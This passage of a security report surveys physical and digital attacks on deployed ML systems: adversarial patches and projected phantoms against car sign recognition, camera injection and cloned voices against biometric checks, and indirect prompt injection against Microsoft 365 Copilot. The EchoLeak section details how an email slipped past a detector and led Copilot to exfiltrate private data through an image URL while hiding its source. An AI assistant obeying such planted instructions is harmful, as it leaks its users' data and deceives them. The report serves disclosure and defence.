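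Their first tests used a Tesla Model X with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and the Mobileye 630, a system that warns the driver. The Tesla braked suddenly for an image of a person projected onto the road, as Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* reported, and it followed projected lane markings into the lane for oncoming traffic. The Mobileye device displayed a false speed limit. A related paper, *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021), reports that the device gave a false notification when a drone projected a sign.

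In later tests the researchers inserted a few frames of a stop sign into an advertisement on a roadside screen, and a Tesla with the newer hardware 3 stopped in the road. According to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a 2020 WIRED article reproduced by Ben-Gurion University, the sign had to appear for 0.42 seconds to mislead the Tesla reliably and for 0.125 seconds to mislead the Mobileye. Nassi and colleagues give 0.125 seconds for the Tesla on their website. Either time is short enough for a driver to miss the sign.

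The model recognised a stop sign or a person that did appear in the camera's image, but nothing in the system could distinguish a picture of an object from the object itself. These attacks required neither a gradient nor a surrogate model.

Threatpost reports that, according to the researchers, Mobileye said there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", since the system had seen an image of a sign and accepted it. Tesla at first declined to comment because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign feature in the car's software. The researchers replied that this had nothing to do with the car braking for a projected person or steering towards oncoming traffic. Tesla later told them that Autopilot is only for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel.

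The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should not have detected an object where there was only light. Nassi and colleagues believe that the car followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and braked based on the camera alone. A car that ignored every object detected only by its camera would sometimes fail to brake for a real obstacle. Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the self-driving company Cruise, told WIRED that these attacks would not work on most fully autonomous cars, because those cars also measure distances with lidar, a laser-based sensor. His argument is convincing for a person projected onto the road, but less so for a stop sign on a screen, since a real stop sign is also flat. The researchers did not test cars with lidar.

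The researchers proposed a defence that uses only the camera. Four small neural networks examine a detected object's light, context, surface and depth, and the system combines their results. In the researchers' own tests, it caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real objects.

### Four cars on a car-park roof

Most of these tests involved one or two car models, often old ones, so they could not show how common the weaknesses were. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, made a broader comparison. The researchers, mostly from the University of California, Irvine, borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The cars were four of these five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. The researchers agreed with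 the manufacturers not to say which result belongs to which car, so they call the cars C1 to C4.

Wang and colleagues tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs by putting printed patches on them. They chose the three published attacks that had already hidden physical signs from models other than the one used to design them: RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues; SIB, from 2019; and FTE, from 2022, which had reportedly worked on an unnamed commercial car. No code was public, so they rebuilt all three attacks with advice from the original researchers. They computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, both widely used to find objects in images.

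The researchers then drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as a success only if the car never displayed the sign when the driver needed it. For a stop sign, the driver needs it before the car passes the sign. The cars displayed speed limits only as they passed the sign, which is when the new limit starts to apply.

| Car | Stop-sign attacks that worked | Speed-limit attacks that worked | Remembered a sign after 60 seconds |
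|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | Feature not present | No |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Feature not present | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Feature not present | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when they moved the attacks from one research model to another. But both worked in all three runs, so C2's stop-sign recognition had a serious and repeatable weakness. The researchers informed the makers of all four cars, and their paper reports no reply or fix.

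Three runs per combination can't rule out that other attacks work some of the time. An attack with a true success rate of 30% would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The researchers explain that testing each car already took more than two hours, and that the light would have changed too much over many more runs for a fair comparison.

They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure includes every car sold by five brands, although they tested one model from each of four of those brands. A brand may use different cameras or software in its other models, so "at least" is hard to justify.

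### Signs that the car remembers

Wang and colleagues noticed that some cars kept displaying signs that were no longer there. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, and waited up to a minute before driving past where it had stood. C2, C3 and C4 retained the sign every time and dropped it only after passing that place. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one video frame to the next, typically keeps an object for three seconds at most.

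Hiding a sign is much harder when the car stores the signs it detects. The attack fails if, at any point in the approach, the car detects the sign for long enough to store it. Storage makes it easier to place a false sign, because the car only has to detect it once.

Suppose the car gets $m$ such views and the attack succeeds in each with probability $p$. If the views are independent, the chances of success are

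$$p^m \ \text{ for hiding a sign}, \qquad 1-(1-p)^m \ \text{ for a false one}.$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of success in each of five views, it hides a sign in about 3% of approaches but makes a false sign appear in about 97%. A paper that averaged over video frames would have reported 50% for both. The full formulas of Wang and colleagues let the success rate vary with distance and define $m$ as the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, divided by the distance it travels in the time it needs to store a sign.

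The researchers applied these formulas to the three hiding attacks with white-box access, the attacker's best case. RP2 hid a stop sign in nearly every frame at more than 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average of 56.8% looks respectable, yet a car that approached the sign would almost certainly recognise it before passing. With memory taken into account, the estimate falls to 6.6%. FTE drops from 47.5% to 5.2%, and SIB, the most consistent of the three, from 87.1% to 45.1%. (A sign that comes and goes between frames could also serve as a warning of an attack.)

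Memory can also change which attack looks better. SIB includes a method for creating false signs, but its hiding attack was stronger when success was averaged over frames, as is usual. Once memory was taken into account, the hiding attack had a 12.4% chance of success on six research models that the attacker had not used, and the false sign had a 64.2% chance. Wang and colleagues did not try false signs on the four cars, so their advantage in commercial products remains a prediction. The projected signs and lane stickers fit this prediction, although nobody has shown that the older Teslas had this kind of memory.

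An attack that makes the car misread a sign, as in McAfee's test, has to work close to the sign if the software replaces earlier readings with later ones, and from far away if the software keeps the first reading.

### Why research models were a poor guide

The next table compares each attack's results on research models with its results on the cars. The middle columns come from the six models mentioned above.

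| Attack | Transfer rate in its original paper | Average over frames | Estimate with sign memory | Combinations that worked on cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

Allowing for memory lowers the average success rate from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% on the cars. Wang and colleagues conclude that memory may be a major reason why the attacks rarely worked on the cars. It can't be the only reason, because C1 showed no sign of memory and still resisted all six attacks.

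The estimate also depends on the views being independent. The same patch in the same light probably has much the same effect from one second to the next, so an attack that succeeds in one view will probably succeed in the next. This seems to have happened with C2, which remembers stop signs, yet two attacks hid them for the whole approach in every run. The formula may therefore make hiding a sign look harder than it is.

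The rooftop tests have a similar bias. Suppose a car can detect a sign at 30 metres and needs one second to store it. The car gets about two one-second views of the sign at 30 mph and about 13 at 5 mph. If an attack works in 80% of independent views, the sign would stay hidden for the whole approach 64% of the time at 30 mph, but only about 5% of the time at 5 mph. The cars with memory might therefore do worse on an ordinary road than they did on the roof, although motion blur could weaken the attack.

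The ranking of the attacks is even harder to explain. FTE had the best published transfer rate but failed on every car, while RP2 had the worst and produced one of the two successes. Poor reproduction probably wasn't the cause, at least for FTE, since the rebuilt version did about as well on its surrogate model as the original had (98.7% against 98.8%). More likely, an attack's transfer rate between two research models is a poor predictor of its success on a third model with unknown training data and design. Wang and colleagues can only guess why C2 was so vulnerable. Its maker may have tuned the stop-sign detector to avoid false alarms, or may still use an older type of model.

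Results on research models can overstate or understate how vulnerable a commercial system is. Three of the four cars resisted every attack tested, but C2 was more vulnerable to RP2 than the research models in the original paper, and the Mobileye camera in McAfee's test was easier to mislead than McAfee's own classifier. A manufacturer therefore can't tell from published attack rates whether its own product is safe and has to test the complete car.

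### Why not just take the sign down?

Anyone who can put a patch on a stop sign could also remove the sign, cover it or turn it round. Gilmer and colleagues raised this objection in 2018, when stickers on stop signs had become a standard example in research on images. Removing the sign works on every make of car and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

A missing sign also affects human drivers, so somebody may report it soon. An altered sign can look normal to people and mislead only cars with a certain camera, perhaps for weeks. McAfee's tape fits this description, but the patches in the rooftop tests fit it less well because they covered parts of the sign with large, strange patterns.

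Another answer is that taking a sign down can't make a car read 35 as 85, brake for a person who isn't there or steer into the wrong lane. An attacker could put up an ordinary false sign, but human drivers would see it too. Nassi and colleagues add that physical changes require visiting the site and leave evidence, while using a hacked billboard or a drone with a projector does neither.

The objection is therefore strong for hiding a sign, but much weaker for false signs, lanes and obstacles. The results of Wang and colleagues strengthen it for hidden signs, because an attacker would have to know which car was coming, find an attack that works on it and print a large patch, whereas removing the sign with a screwdriver would affect every car. A car that can cope with a missing stop sign, for instance by slowing at any junction where it can't establish who has right of way, would be safer against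 vandals, storms and adversarial patches.

Little evidence suggests that criminals have used any of these methods, but the available statements are old. In 2019, Tesla said it had never seen a customer affected by the research in Keen Lab's report. The phantom researchers said in early 2020 that nobody had encountered such an attack outside a test. The lack of reports is some evidence that stickers and tape have not been used, since they would remain at the scene of an accident. But a half-second image on a billboard would be easy to miss, and the driver might report only that the car braked for no reason.

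### Written instructions and legal duties

Sign recognition of the kind in these tests detects only a limited set of signs, so it can't interpret a sentence on a roadside board. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can read that sentence. If a car or drone used such a model to navigate, an attacker could put up a board with an instruction on it, and the model might follow it. This would be indirect prompt injection through a camera. The tests by Trail of Bits and DeepKeep have shown that assistants can act on text inside images.

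The attacker would not need expectation over transformation for this, because large lettering is already readable from many distances and angles. A moving camera would probably not pick up nearly invisible text like DeepKeep's, so the lettering on the board would have to be visible to people too, though they might take it for a joke or an advertisement. The danger would depend mostly on how much the software lets the model decide. A separate braking system that ignores the model's output would limit the harm from a false instruction to drive on.

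Manufacturers have legal duties on cybersecurity in many countries. Under UN Regulation No. 155, which the European Union applies, a vehicle type can be approved only if its maker has a system for identifying and managing cyber risks, including after the cars are sold. The regulation's requirements are less clear for a taped sign, because nobody has touched the car's electronics. Mobileye's answer to the phantom researchers shows how a company might argue that no security flaw exists. A regulator could avoid the argument over whether a misread sign counts as a cyberattack by requiring tests of the finished car with altered and false signs.

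## Identity and age checks: masks, injected video and cloned voices

Unlike a carmaker, a bank that checks a customer's face through an app doesn't choose the camera. The picture comes from the customer's own phone, so a thief posing as a customer controls the device that takes it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the phone takes a picture or video and a trusted server checks it. Earlier research had mostly focused on whether the server's learned models resist adversarial examples, but this study examined the procedure around the models, which is also where most of the attacks in this section succeeded.

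### From a face to a decision

A neural network, trained in much the same way as Gmail's text encoder, first turns the picture into a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Pictures of the same person should give similar vectors. The system stores one vector, $a$, when the customer enrols, and computes another, $b$, at each later check. A common measure of their similarity is

$$s = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

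which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers and the stored one is (0.6, 0.8). A new image of the customer in different light gives (0.8, 0.6), so the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A stranger's image gives (1, 0), for a similarity of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the system accepts the customer and rejects the stranger.

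In practice, the scores of genuine users and impostors overlap, because people age, wear glasses and have relatives who look like them. A false acceptance occurs when the system accepts an impostor, and a false rejection occurs when it rejects the right person. The table shows a hypothetical bank with 100,000 genuine logins and 1,000 impostor attempts a day.

| Threshold | False acceptance rate | Impostors accepted per day | False rejection rate | Customers refused per day |
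|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 10 | 0.2% | 200 |
| 0.85 | 0.1% | 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days | 5% | 5,000 |

The bank can move up or down this table by changing one number, but it needs a better model or better pictures to reduce both kinds of error at once.

False acceptance rates usually describe strangers who make no effort to look like the customer. But a thief with a photograph of the customer might score 0.96, which is higher than some of the customer's own attempts and would pass every threshold in the table. A more accurate face model doesn't help, since it will match the photograph to the customer more reliably.

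Many systems therefore use a second model for liveness detection, to check whether a live person is in front of the camera. It may test for the texture of paper, the glare of a screen or a lack of depth, and some versions require the user to blink or turn their head. This model has its own score, threshold and errors. If face matching wrongly refuses 1% of customers and the liveness check wrongly refuses 5%, and the errors are independent, about 6% of customers fail at least one of them.

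### Two ways to supply a false face

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the sensor a false object, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a silicone mask. In camera injection, the attacker feeds false images into the software in place of the camera's signal.

| | Presentation attack | Camera injection |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the model | A camera's picture of a false object | Image data that the attacker prepared |
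| Possible traces | Paper texture, glare, screen edges, missing depth | Signs of editing, or none if the video is genuine |
| What helps the defender | Liveness detection, extra sensors, controlled light | Proof that the camera, the device and the app are genuine |

A liveness model that detects paper and glass may therefore miss an injected video. The trade publication Biometric Update, in its *2026 Injection Attack Detection Market Report and Buyer's Guide* (2026), lists virtual cameras (programs that pose as a camera) and emulators (programs that imitate a phone) among the tools for injection. It also calls injection one of the fastest-growing threats to digital identity, but makes that claim in an advertisement for a market report.

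Researchers have made adversarial examples for faces, including patterned spectacle frames, hats, make-up and stickers. Like altered road signs, these must keep working as the view changes. *Red Bleed* (Hu, Wang and Chang, 2025) points out that such attacks typically require white-box access or training data and often ignore the liveness check. An attacker who uses a genuine picture of the right person doesn't need access to the model or its gradients.

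### A false camera for Windows Hello

Windows Hello lets people sign in to Windows with a PIN, a fingerprint or their face. Face sign-in uses a camera with one sensor for colour and one for near-infrared light, which people can't see. The camera may be built into the computer or plugged into a USB port. Omer Tsarfati of the security company CyberArk looked for a weakness in the camera's connection to Windows rather than in the face model.

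A USB device identifies itself by sending the computer a description. According to Tsarfati (2021), *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery*, the USB specification gives the computer no way to verify this description, so any device can imitate any other. Tsarfati built a device that identified itself as a compatible camera and sent stored pictures to Windows. He also found that sign-in used only the infrared pictures. In one test, the device sent genuine infrared pictures of the enrolled user along with colour pictures of the cartoon character SpongeBob, and Windows accepted them.

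The face model correctly matched the infrared pictures, which did show the right person. The attack worked because the system wrongly assumed that pictures from any device identifying itself as a camera must show whoever is now sitting at the computer. Tsarfati compares this with a fake keyboard, which is little use to a thief who doesn't know the password. A face isn't secret, so a thief who can choose what the camera sends already has most of what he needs.

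The thief still needed the victim's computer, custom hardware and an infrared picture of the victim. Tsarfati suggested taking the picture with a camera hidden in a lift, for example, or from across a street. He thought a skilled person or a learned model could also make one from an ordinary colour photograph, but he had not tested this. He knew of no malicious use. Microsoft's record of the flaw, *Windows Hello Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2021), lists it as unexploited and describes exploitation as "less likely".

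Microsoft released a fix for the vulnerability, CVE-2021-34466, on 13 July 2021. According to Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021), Windows now accepts only trusted cameras for face sign-in. People who had already enrolled had to enter their PIN once after the update. When new users enrol, Windows automatically trusts the camera they use. Owners can also block all external cameras for face sign-in and still use them for video calls. A separate feature, Enhanced Sign-in Security, protects against the attack with special hardware, drivers and firmware that the computer's manufacturer installs.

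An attacker could get around the list of trusted cameras if Windows recognises a camera by information that another device can copy. Three weeks after the fix, Tsarfati wrote that an attacker could still duplicate a trusted external camera, and he recommended that the computer validate the camera's integrity before trusting it. For example, the camera could sign its pictures with a secret key, and the computer could check the signatures. An attacker who copied the camera's identifying information would still lack the key. Users of a laptop with a suitable built-in camera lose nothing by blocking external cameras, but blocking them is no use on a desktop computer whose only camera is external.

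### A screen that shines in infrared

Even when a system can trust its camera, an attacker can show that camera a fake face. SySS's *Biometricks* describes how Matthias Deeg and Philipp Buchegger of the German security company got past Windows Hello in 2017 with a paper printout made from a near-infrared photograph of the user's face. Many people still considered infrared face checks safe from replayed video, because a printout can't move and ordinary screens don't show near-infrared pictures.

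Hu and colleagues removed that obstacle by modifying an ordinary liquid crystal display for less than $400. They recorded infrared video of 22 volunteers, played it to Windows Hello camera modules from Dell, HP and Lenovo, and reported a success rate of 100%. They also trained a model to turn colour video into infrared video, which Tsarfati had thought possible, and the converted video worked 97.93% of the time. This method still needed at least one matching pair of colour and infrared pictures of the victim, so photographs from social media would not have been enough.

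All these tests used the default settings. An optional feature, enhanced anti-spoofing, also checks the colour camera, and the attack failed when the researchers switched it on. However, the feature makes sign-in slower and less reliable in poor light, and users can no longer keep a shutter closed over the colour camera.

Microsoft has since made part of that trade-off for all users. Its April 2025 update requires the colour camera to see a face at sign-in (Microsoft, 2025). The German technology site Heise reports in *Windows: Unlocking with facial recognition no longer in the dark* that face sign-in stopped working in darkness as a result. In the earlier table's terms, Microsoft accepted a false rejection rate of 100% in dark rooms to make false acceptances harder. The new rule should also stop a false camera that sends a colour image of SpongeBob, but not one that sends a colour image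 of a face.

Microsoft's *CVE-2025-26644* classifies the infrared-screen attack as inadequate handling of "adversarial input perturbations". The attack used recorded video of an unaltered face, so that label would better suit a computed pattern on a pair of glasses. A vendor who responded with adversarial training against small pixel changes would not have fixed the vulnerability.

### The Shanghai invoice fraud

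Criminals in China were using camera injection well before the Windows Hello finding. The tax platform through which Chinese companies issue official invoices checked the face of the person registering. Prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, with deceiving this check so that a shell company could issue false invoices. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* relays the prosecutors' account and a report in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph.

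The group bought high-definition photographs and personal data on the black market. They animated the photographs so that the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, then substituted the videos for the phone camera's images. An unnamed suspect said the camera never started. Asking a user to blink defeats a printed photograph, but the faces in these videos could blink.

Photographs for these attacks were cheap to buy. In July 2020, Xinhua reporters Yan, Yan and Chen (2020), in *谁在出卖我们的人脸信息？* ("Who is selling our face data?"), found a seller offering photographs of people holding their identity cards for 0.5 yuan each. The seller had 20,000 sets and would sell them only as a batch, which comes to about 10,000 yuan. Others sold tools and lessons for animating the pictures.

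The false invoices totaled 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), and the pair had operated since 2018. Prosecutors announced the case in January 2021. Zhu reports in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* that a court sentenced two people to jail and fined them up to 70,000 yuan. The face-check case grew out of a larger invoice investigation, and the convictions were for infringing citizens' personal information, according to *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (Yuan, 2021), a newspaper report on a briefing by the prosecutors. Yuan adds that the group had helped other people pass checks in apps for government services, security, payments and shopping.

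This is much better evidence of real use than there is for altered road signs. It includes convictions and a suspect's description of the method. It does not include a technical analysis by an outside expert or the name of the face-recognition vendor. It also omits the number of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

The sum is less certain than it looks, because English-language catalogues treat the total value of the invoices as a loss. MITRE (2023) reports "losses of over $77 million", and AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, says that the two people "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million". But a forger earns a fee rather than the invoice's value, and the buyer uses the invoice to claim an expense that never occurred. Yuan describes these invoices as ordinary VAT invoices, which generally don't let the buyer reclaim the VAT. If companies paying China's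 standard 25% profit tax had used all of them as false expenses, the state would have lost at most 125 million yuan, about $19 million. The South China Morning Post says only that the group made "millions of yuan".

In a second Chinese case, 430,000 yuan ($60,680) disappeared within minutes from the account of a Beijing woman named Li in June 2021, according to Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022). A caller posing as a police officer had persuaded her to move her savings to a new account at the Bank of Communications, where a face check was supposed to protect transfers. The check failed to protect Li, but without the bank's records she can't establish whether the thieves used a mask, an injected video or some way around the check.

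### Age checks have no one to compare you with

Age estimation uses the same camera path as a face login, but it doesn't compare the face with a stored vector. A model estimates an age from the picture, and the service compares the estimate with a threshold. If a site for adults sets the threshold at 18, a 16-year-old gets in whenever the estimate is at least two years too high. If the site raises the threshold to 25, the same teenager gets in only if the estimate is at least nine years too high, but a 22-year-old with an accurate estimate has to prove their age some other way.

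An age check is easier to attack than a bank's identity check because it has no reference photo to compare the face with. A thief needs a picture of a particular bank customer, but a teenager can use any adult's face, and only the liveness check can stop them.

In July 2025, when new British rules on age checks took effect, The Verge and PC Gamer reported that users of the chat service Discord were passing its facial age check with a character from the video game *Death Stranding*. This was a presentation attack, because they pointed the camera at the game on a screen. The check, supplied by k-ID, required users to move their mouths, and the game lets players change the character's expression. The character has the face of a middle-aged actor, so the age model may well have estimated its age correctly, but it could not detect that the face did not belong to anyone in the room.

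Discord said that the face scan ran on the user's own device and that the video never left it. This protects privacy, and many people would refuse to send a website a video of their face just to read messages. But the server then has no video to check for signs that the camera was pointed at a screen, so it must rely on a result computed on hardware that the user controls. Cylance had the same difficulty with a model that ran on its customers' computers. Moving the video to a server would give the vendor more to inspect, but would require collecting the faces of millions of people, many of them children.

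### Cloned voices on the telephone

Voice checks in telephone banking work much like face matching. A network turns the caller's voice into a vector, and the system compares it with the vector from enrolment. The bank controls even less of the equipment, because the call may come from any telephone. An attacker can play a recording to the microphone, which is a presentation attack, or feed it straight into the call.

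In February 2023, Joseph Cox, a journalist at Vice, used a clone of his own voice, made with a service from the company ElevenLabs, to get into his account at the British bank Lloyds. The bank's automated system asked for his date of birth and then for the phrase "my voice is my password". It rejected the clone at first. Cox then gave the ElevenLabs service more text to make the speech sound more natural, and the bank's system accepted the new version. He could then hear his balance and recent transactions.

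Cox tested one account, with his own voice and a date of birth he knew, so the result gives no success rate. But it shows that a person without special training could find a working clone by trial and error. Lloyds replied that voice recognition was optional and safer than traditional security questions, that it used other layers of protection, and that it had not seen fraudsters use synthetic voices against its customers. The comparison with security questions may be fair, since dates of birth and mothers' maiden names are also easy to find. However, a bank can't replace a customer's voice after someone clones it, as it could a stolen password.

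In November 2024, 21 months after Cox's test, the BBC reporter Shari Vahl used a clone of her own voice to get through the voice checks at Santander and Halifax. Halifax belongs to the same group as Lloyds, so the group was still accepting voices as identification at one of its brands.

Asking for a random sentence instead of a fixed phrase would stop somebody who has only a recording, but modern cloning software can generate any sentence. Limiting the number of attempts would help more against Cox's approach, since he learned from his failures. The most useful change is probably to limit what a matching voice allows. For example, a bank could let callers check a balance by voice but require confirmation on a registered device before transferring money.

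### What the tests measured

Banks cannot easily check a vendor's claim that its product detects masks. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested such claims for passive, software-based detection, in which a program analyzes an ordinary picture or video without special sensors or instructions to the user. The test used the attack presentation classification error rate, which is the share of attacks that the software classifies as live people, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate, which is the share of live people it classifies as attacks.

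NIST tested 82 algorithms. The best caught most of the attacks, and combinations did better still, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*. Suppose, for example, that each of two detectors misses 10% of attacks and wrongly rejects 1% of genuine users, and a user must pass both. If their errors are independent, the pair misses only 1% of attacks and rejects about 2% of genuine users. In practice the gain will be smaller, because detectors trained on similar pictures tend to miss the same masks.

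The leading algorithms detected printed photographs and replayed screens easily, but realistic silicone masks were much harder. The company ID R&D claimed an attack error rate near zero on both photographs and screens, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among 'extremely accurate' leaders in NIST PAD test*. In the mask test, only three algorithms rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users, according to a Biometric Update article based on an announcement by Alice, which sells one of the three. The article treats 5% as the most that a working product can tolerate, so by that standard 79 of the 82 algorithms either failed against these masks or did not take part. NIST ran the tests, but both companies chose which of their results to publicise.

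NIST tested pictures of physical attacks, so even a perfect score in this evaluation would be little evidence that a product resists camera injection. Commercial laboratories now test both kinds of attack. BixeLab tried 48 injection attacks on a FaceTec product on Android, iOS and the web, using emulators, virtual cameras and tampering with the software's programming interface. FaceTec announced that none succeeded, according to Biometric Update. If each attack was tried once and the 48 were a random sample of attacks, this result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

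Tests that use masks and screens have also become harder. The laboratory iBeta has added a third level to its presentation-attack test, and Biometric Update reports that Yoti, which also sells age estimation, was the first company to pass it. Passing this level is a better sign than passing an easier one, but a customer should still ask which version of the product the laboratory tested and on which devices, because a face model that resists attacks with one camera path can fail to stop them with another.

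### What the standards ask for

NIST's revised Digital Identity Guidelines, SP 800-63-4, were published in July 2025 and govern how US federal services check identity. They treat injected and forged media as a separate risk from presentation attacks. For remote identity checks, they call for technical controls that increase confidence that the media came from a genuine sensor, such as detecting virtual cameras and emulators, and for checking the submitted media for signs of forgery. The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099, published in 2024, sets out how laboratories should test injection-attack detection, as the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 does for presentation-attack detection.

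To detect a virtual camera, an app looks for known injection programs or signs of a modified operating system, which an attacker who controls the phone tries to hide. Detection is more reliable if the phone has protected hardware that can verify the app and the camera, but a service that requires this hardware excludes people with old phones, and most websites can't access it.

For logins, the guidelines permit a face or other biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone or a security key. They also require a false match rate of no more than 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to the last row of the invented bank's table. The physical authenticator matters more against the attacks described here, because a cloned voice or an animated photograph would pass at any threshold, but the attacker would still have to steal the customer's phone.

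## AI assistants: instructions hidden in mail, calendars and web pages

An AI assistant has a much less definite job than a face check, which only has to accept or reject a picture. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, puts a language model into Outlook, Word and Teams, where an employee can ask it to summarise the week's mail or find the latest figures for a project. To answer, it searches the mail and files that the employee has permission to read. Some of this material comes from strangers, since anyone who knows the employee's address can send a message. In an indirect prompt injection, a message like this contains instructions that the assistant follows.

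Like evading a spam filter, hiding instructions in an email, calendar entry or web page changes the model's input at prediction time. But the attacker usually wants the assistant to take an action, such as sending out a private file, rather than produce a wrong label. The attacker also doesn't need the model's gradients, because ordinary sentences work.

### Why the model can follow a stranger

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The product builds this sequence by joining the vendor's standing instructions $s$, the user's request $u$ and any outside text $d$ that the software has fetched. The model then draws its answer $y$ from

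$$P(y \mid s \,\Vert\, u \,\Vert\, d),$$

where $\Vert$ means that one text follows another. Vendors put markers between the parts and train the model to give some parts more authority than others. However, the model has only learned to respect these markers, and nothing in the computation forces it to. A sentence in $d$ can therefore influence the answer in the same way as a sentence in $u$.

The vendor can't simply train the model to ignore every command in outside text. If a user asks what Anna wants done by Friday, the assistant has to repeat the instructions in Anna's email. If the user asks it to work through a checklist in a shared document, it should carry out the steps. Whether a sentence is a legitimate instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for, not on its wording.

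Attackers once exploited a similar weakness in databases by typing database commands into web forms. Developers largely solved it by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so the text could not run as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that free-form language has no fixed structure to check in this way.

Voice assistants had an earlier form of the same fault. In 2016, Carlini and colleagues played sounds that people heard as noise but phones recognised as spoken commands. A year later, Zhang and colleagues sent commands by ultrasound, which people can't hear. Both times, the assistant treated whatever reached the microphone as a request from its owner.

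### EchoLeak, link by link

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send an employee's private data to an outsider. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft recorded it as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker needed only the employee's email address. The employee didn't have to click anything, only use Copilot later for ordinary work.

The attack began with the email, which contained plain text and no malicious attachment, so an ordinary mail filter was unlikely to stop it.

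When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the software searched for relevant material and added it to the model's input. The attacker couldn't know the question in advance, so the email had to seem relevant to something the employee was likely to ask. Once Copilot retrieved the email, the attacker's text was in the same input as the company's internal documents.

Microsoft had a detection model to catch injected instructions, but it missed this one. According to Reddy and Gujral, this was because the attacker phrased the email as a business request to its human reader, and a crude order addressed to Copilot would have triggered the detector. The attacker also wrote in the email that the answer should not mention it, so that the employee would not learn the source of the problem.

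The injected text then instructed Copilot to put the most sensitive details from its input into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links, but its filter missed links written in a less common format. An employee who clicked the link would have sent the data to the attacker. The researchers removed the need for a click by using the address of a picture, which the application fetches as soon as it displays an answer.

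The last obstacle was that the application would load pictures only from approved addresses, and the attacker's server wasn't among them. But the approved addresses included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other web addresses on request. This service passed the request on to the attacker's server, with the private data in the address.

### What the repair changed

Microsoft took until May 2025 to fix the flaw on its own servers, and disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Kundu reports in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* that the company first tried and failed to block the attack's pathways in the affected applications. It had a fix ready in April but found further weaknesses in May.

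Reddy and Gujral describe two changes Microsoft made. Copilot now strips the overlooked kind of link and embedded pictures from incoming outside content, which makes it harder for an email to place an address in Copilot's answer. Microsoft also reportedly introduced options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts. These options stop the attack at retrieval, but they also leave relevant mail out of answers. Neither change trains the model to distinguish a stranger's instructions from its user's.

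Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak, and no customer is known to have been harmed. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, but only the researchers who reported it are known to have used it. The lack of known victims is somewhat reassuring, since Microsoft runs the service and can examine its records. An employee would probably not have noticed the attack, which looked at most like a picture that failed to load.

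EchoLeak, though called a "first", resembled an earlier attack on the same product. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, that let an email make Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The main difference was that the earlier attack required the user to click the link.

In December 2026, the same research team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. Each began with an email and required no click. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft's injection detector again failed to prevent the attacks and that the data left by three new routes. In one attack, Microsoft's Bing search engine fetched an image address that contained the data. In another, Copilot wrote the address into a document,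 and a background process later opened it. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that this could happen after the conversation had ended. The third route was Copilot's tool for running code, which Microsoft's documentation described as cut off from the network.

Cato knew of no affected customers, and Microsoft has patched all three. Still, the first half of the chain worked much as it had in 2025. Blocking a route by which data can leave a product stops every injection that depends on that route, but new features keep adding routes.

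### Calendar invitations to Gemini

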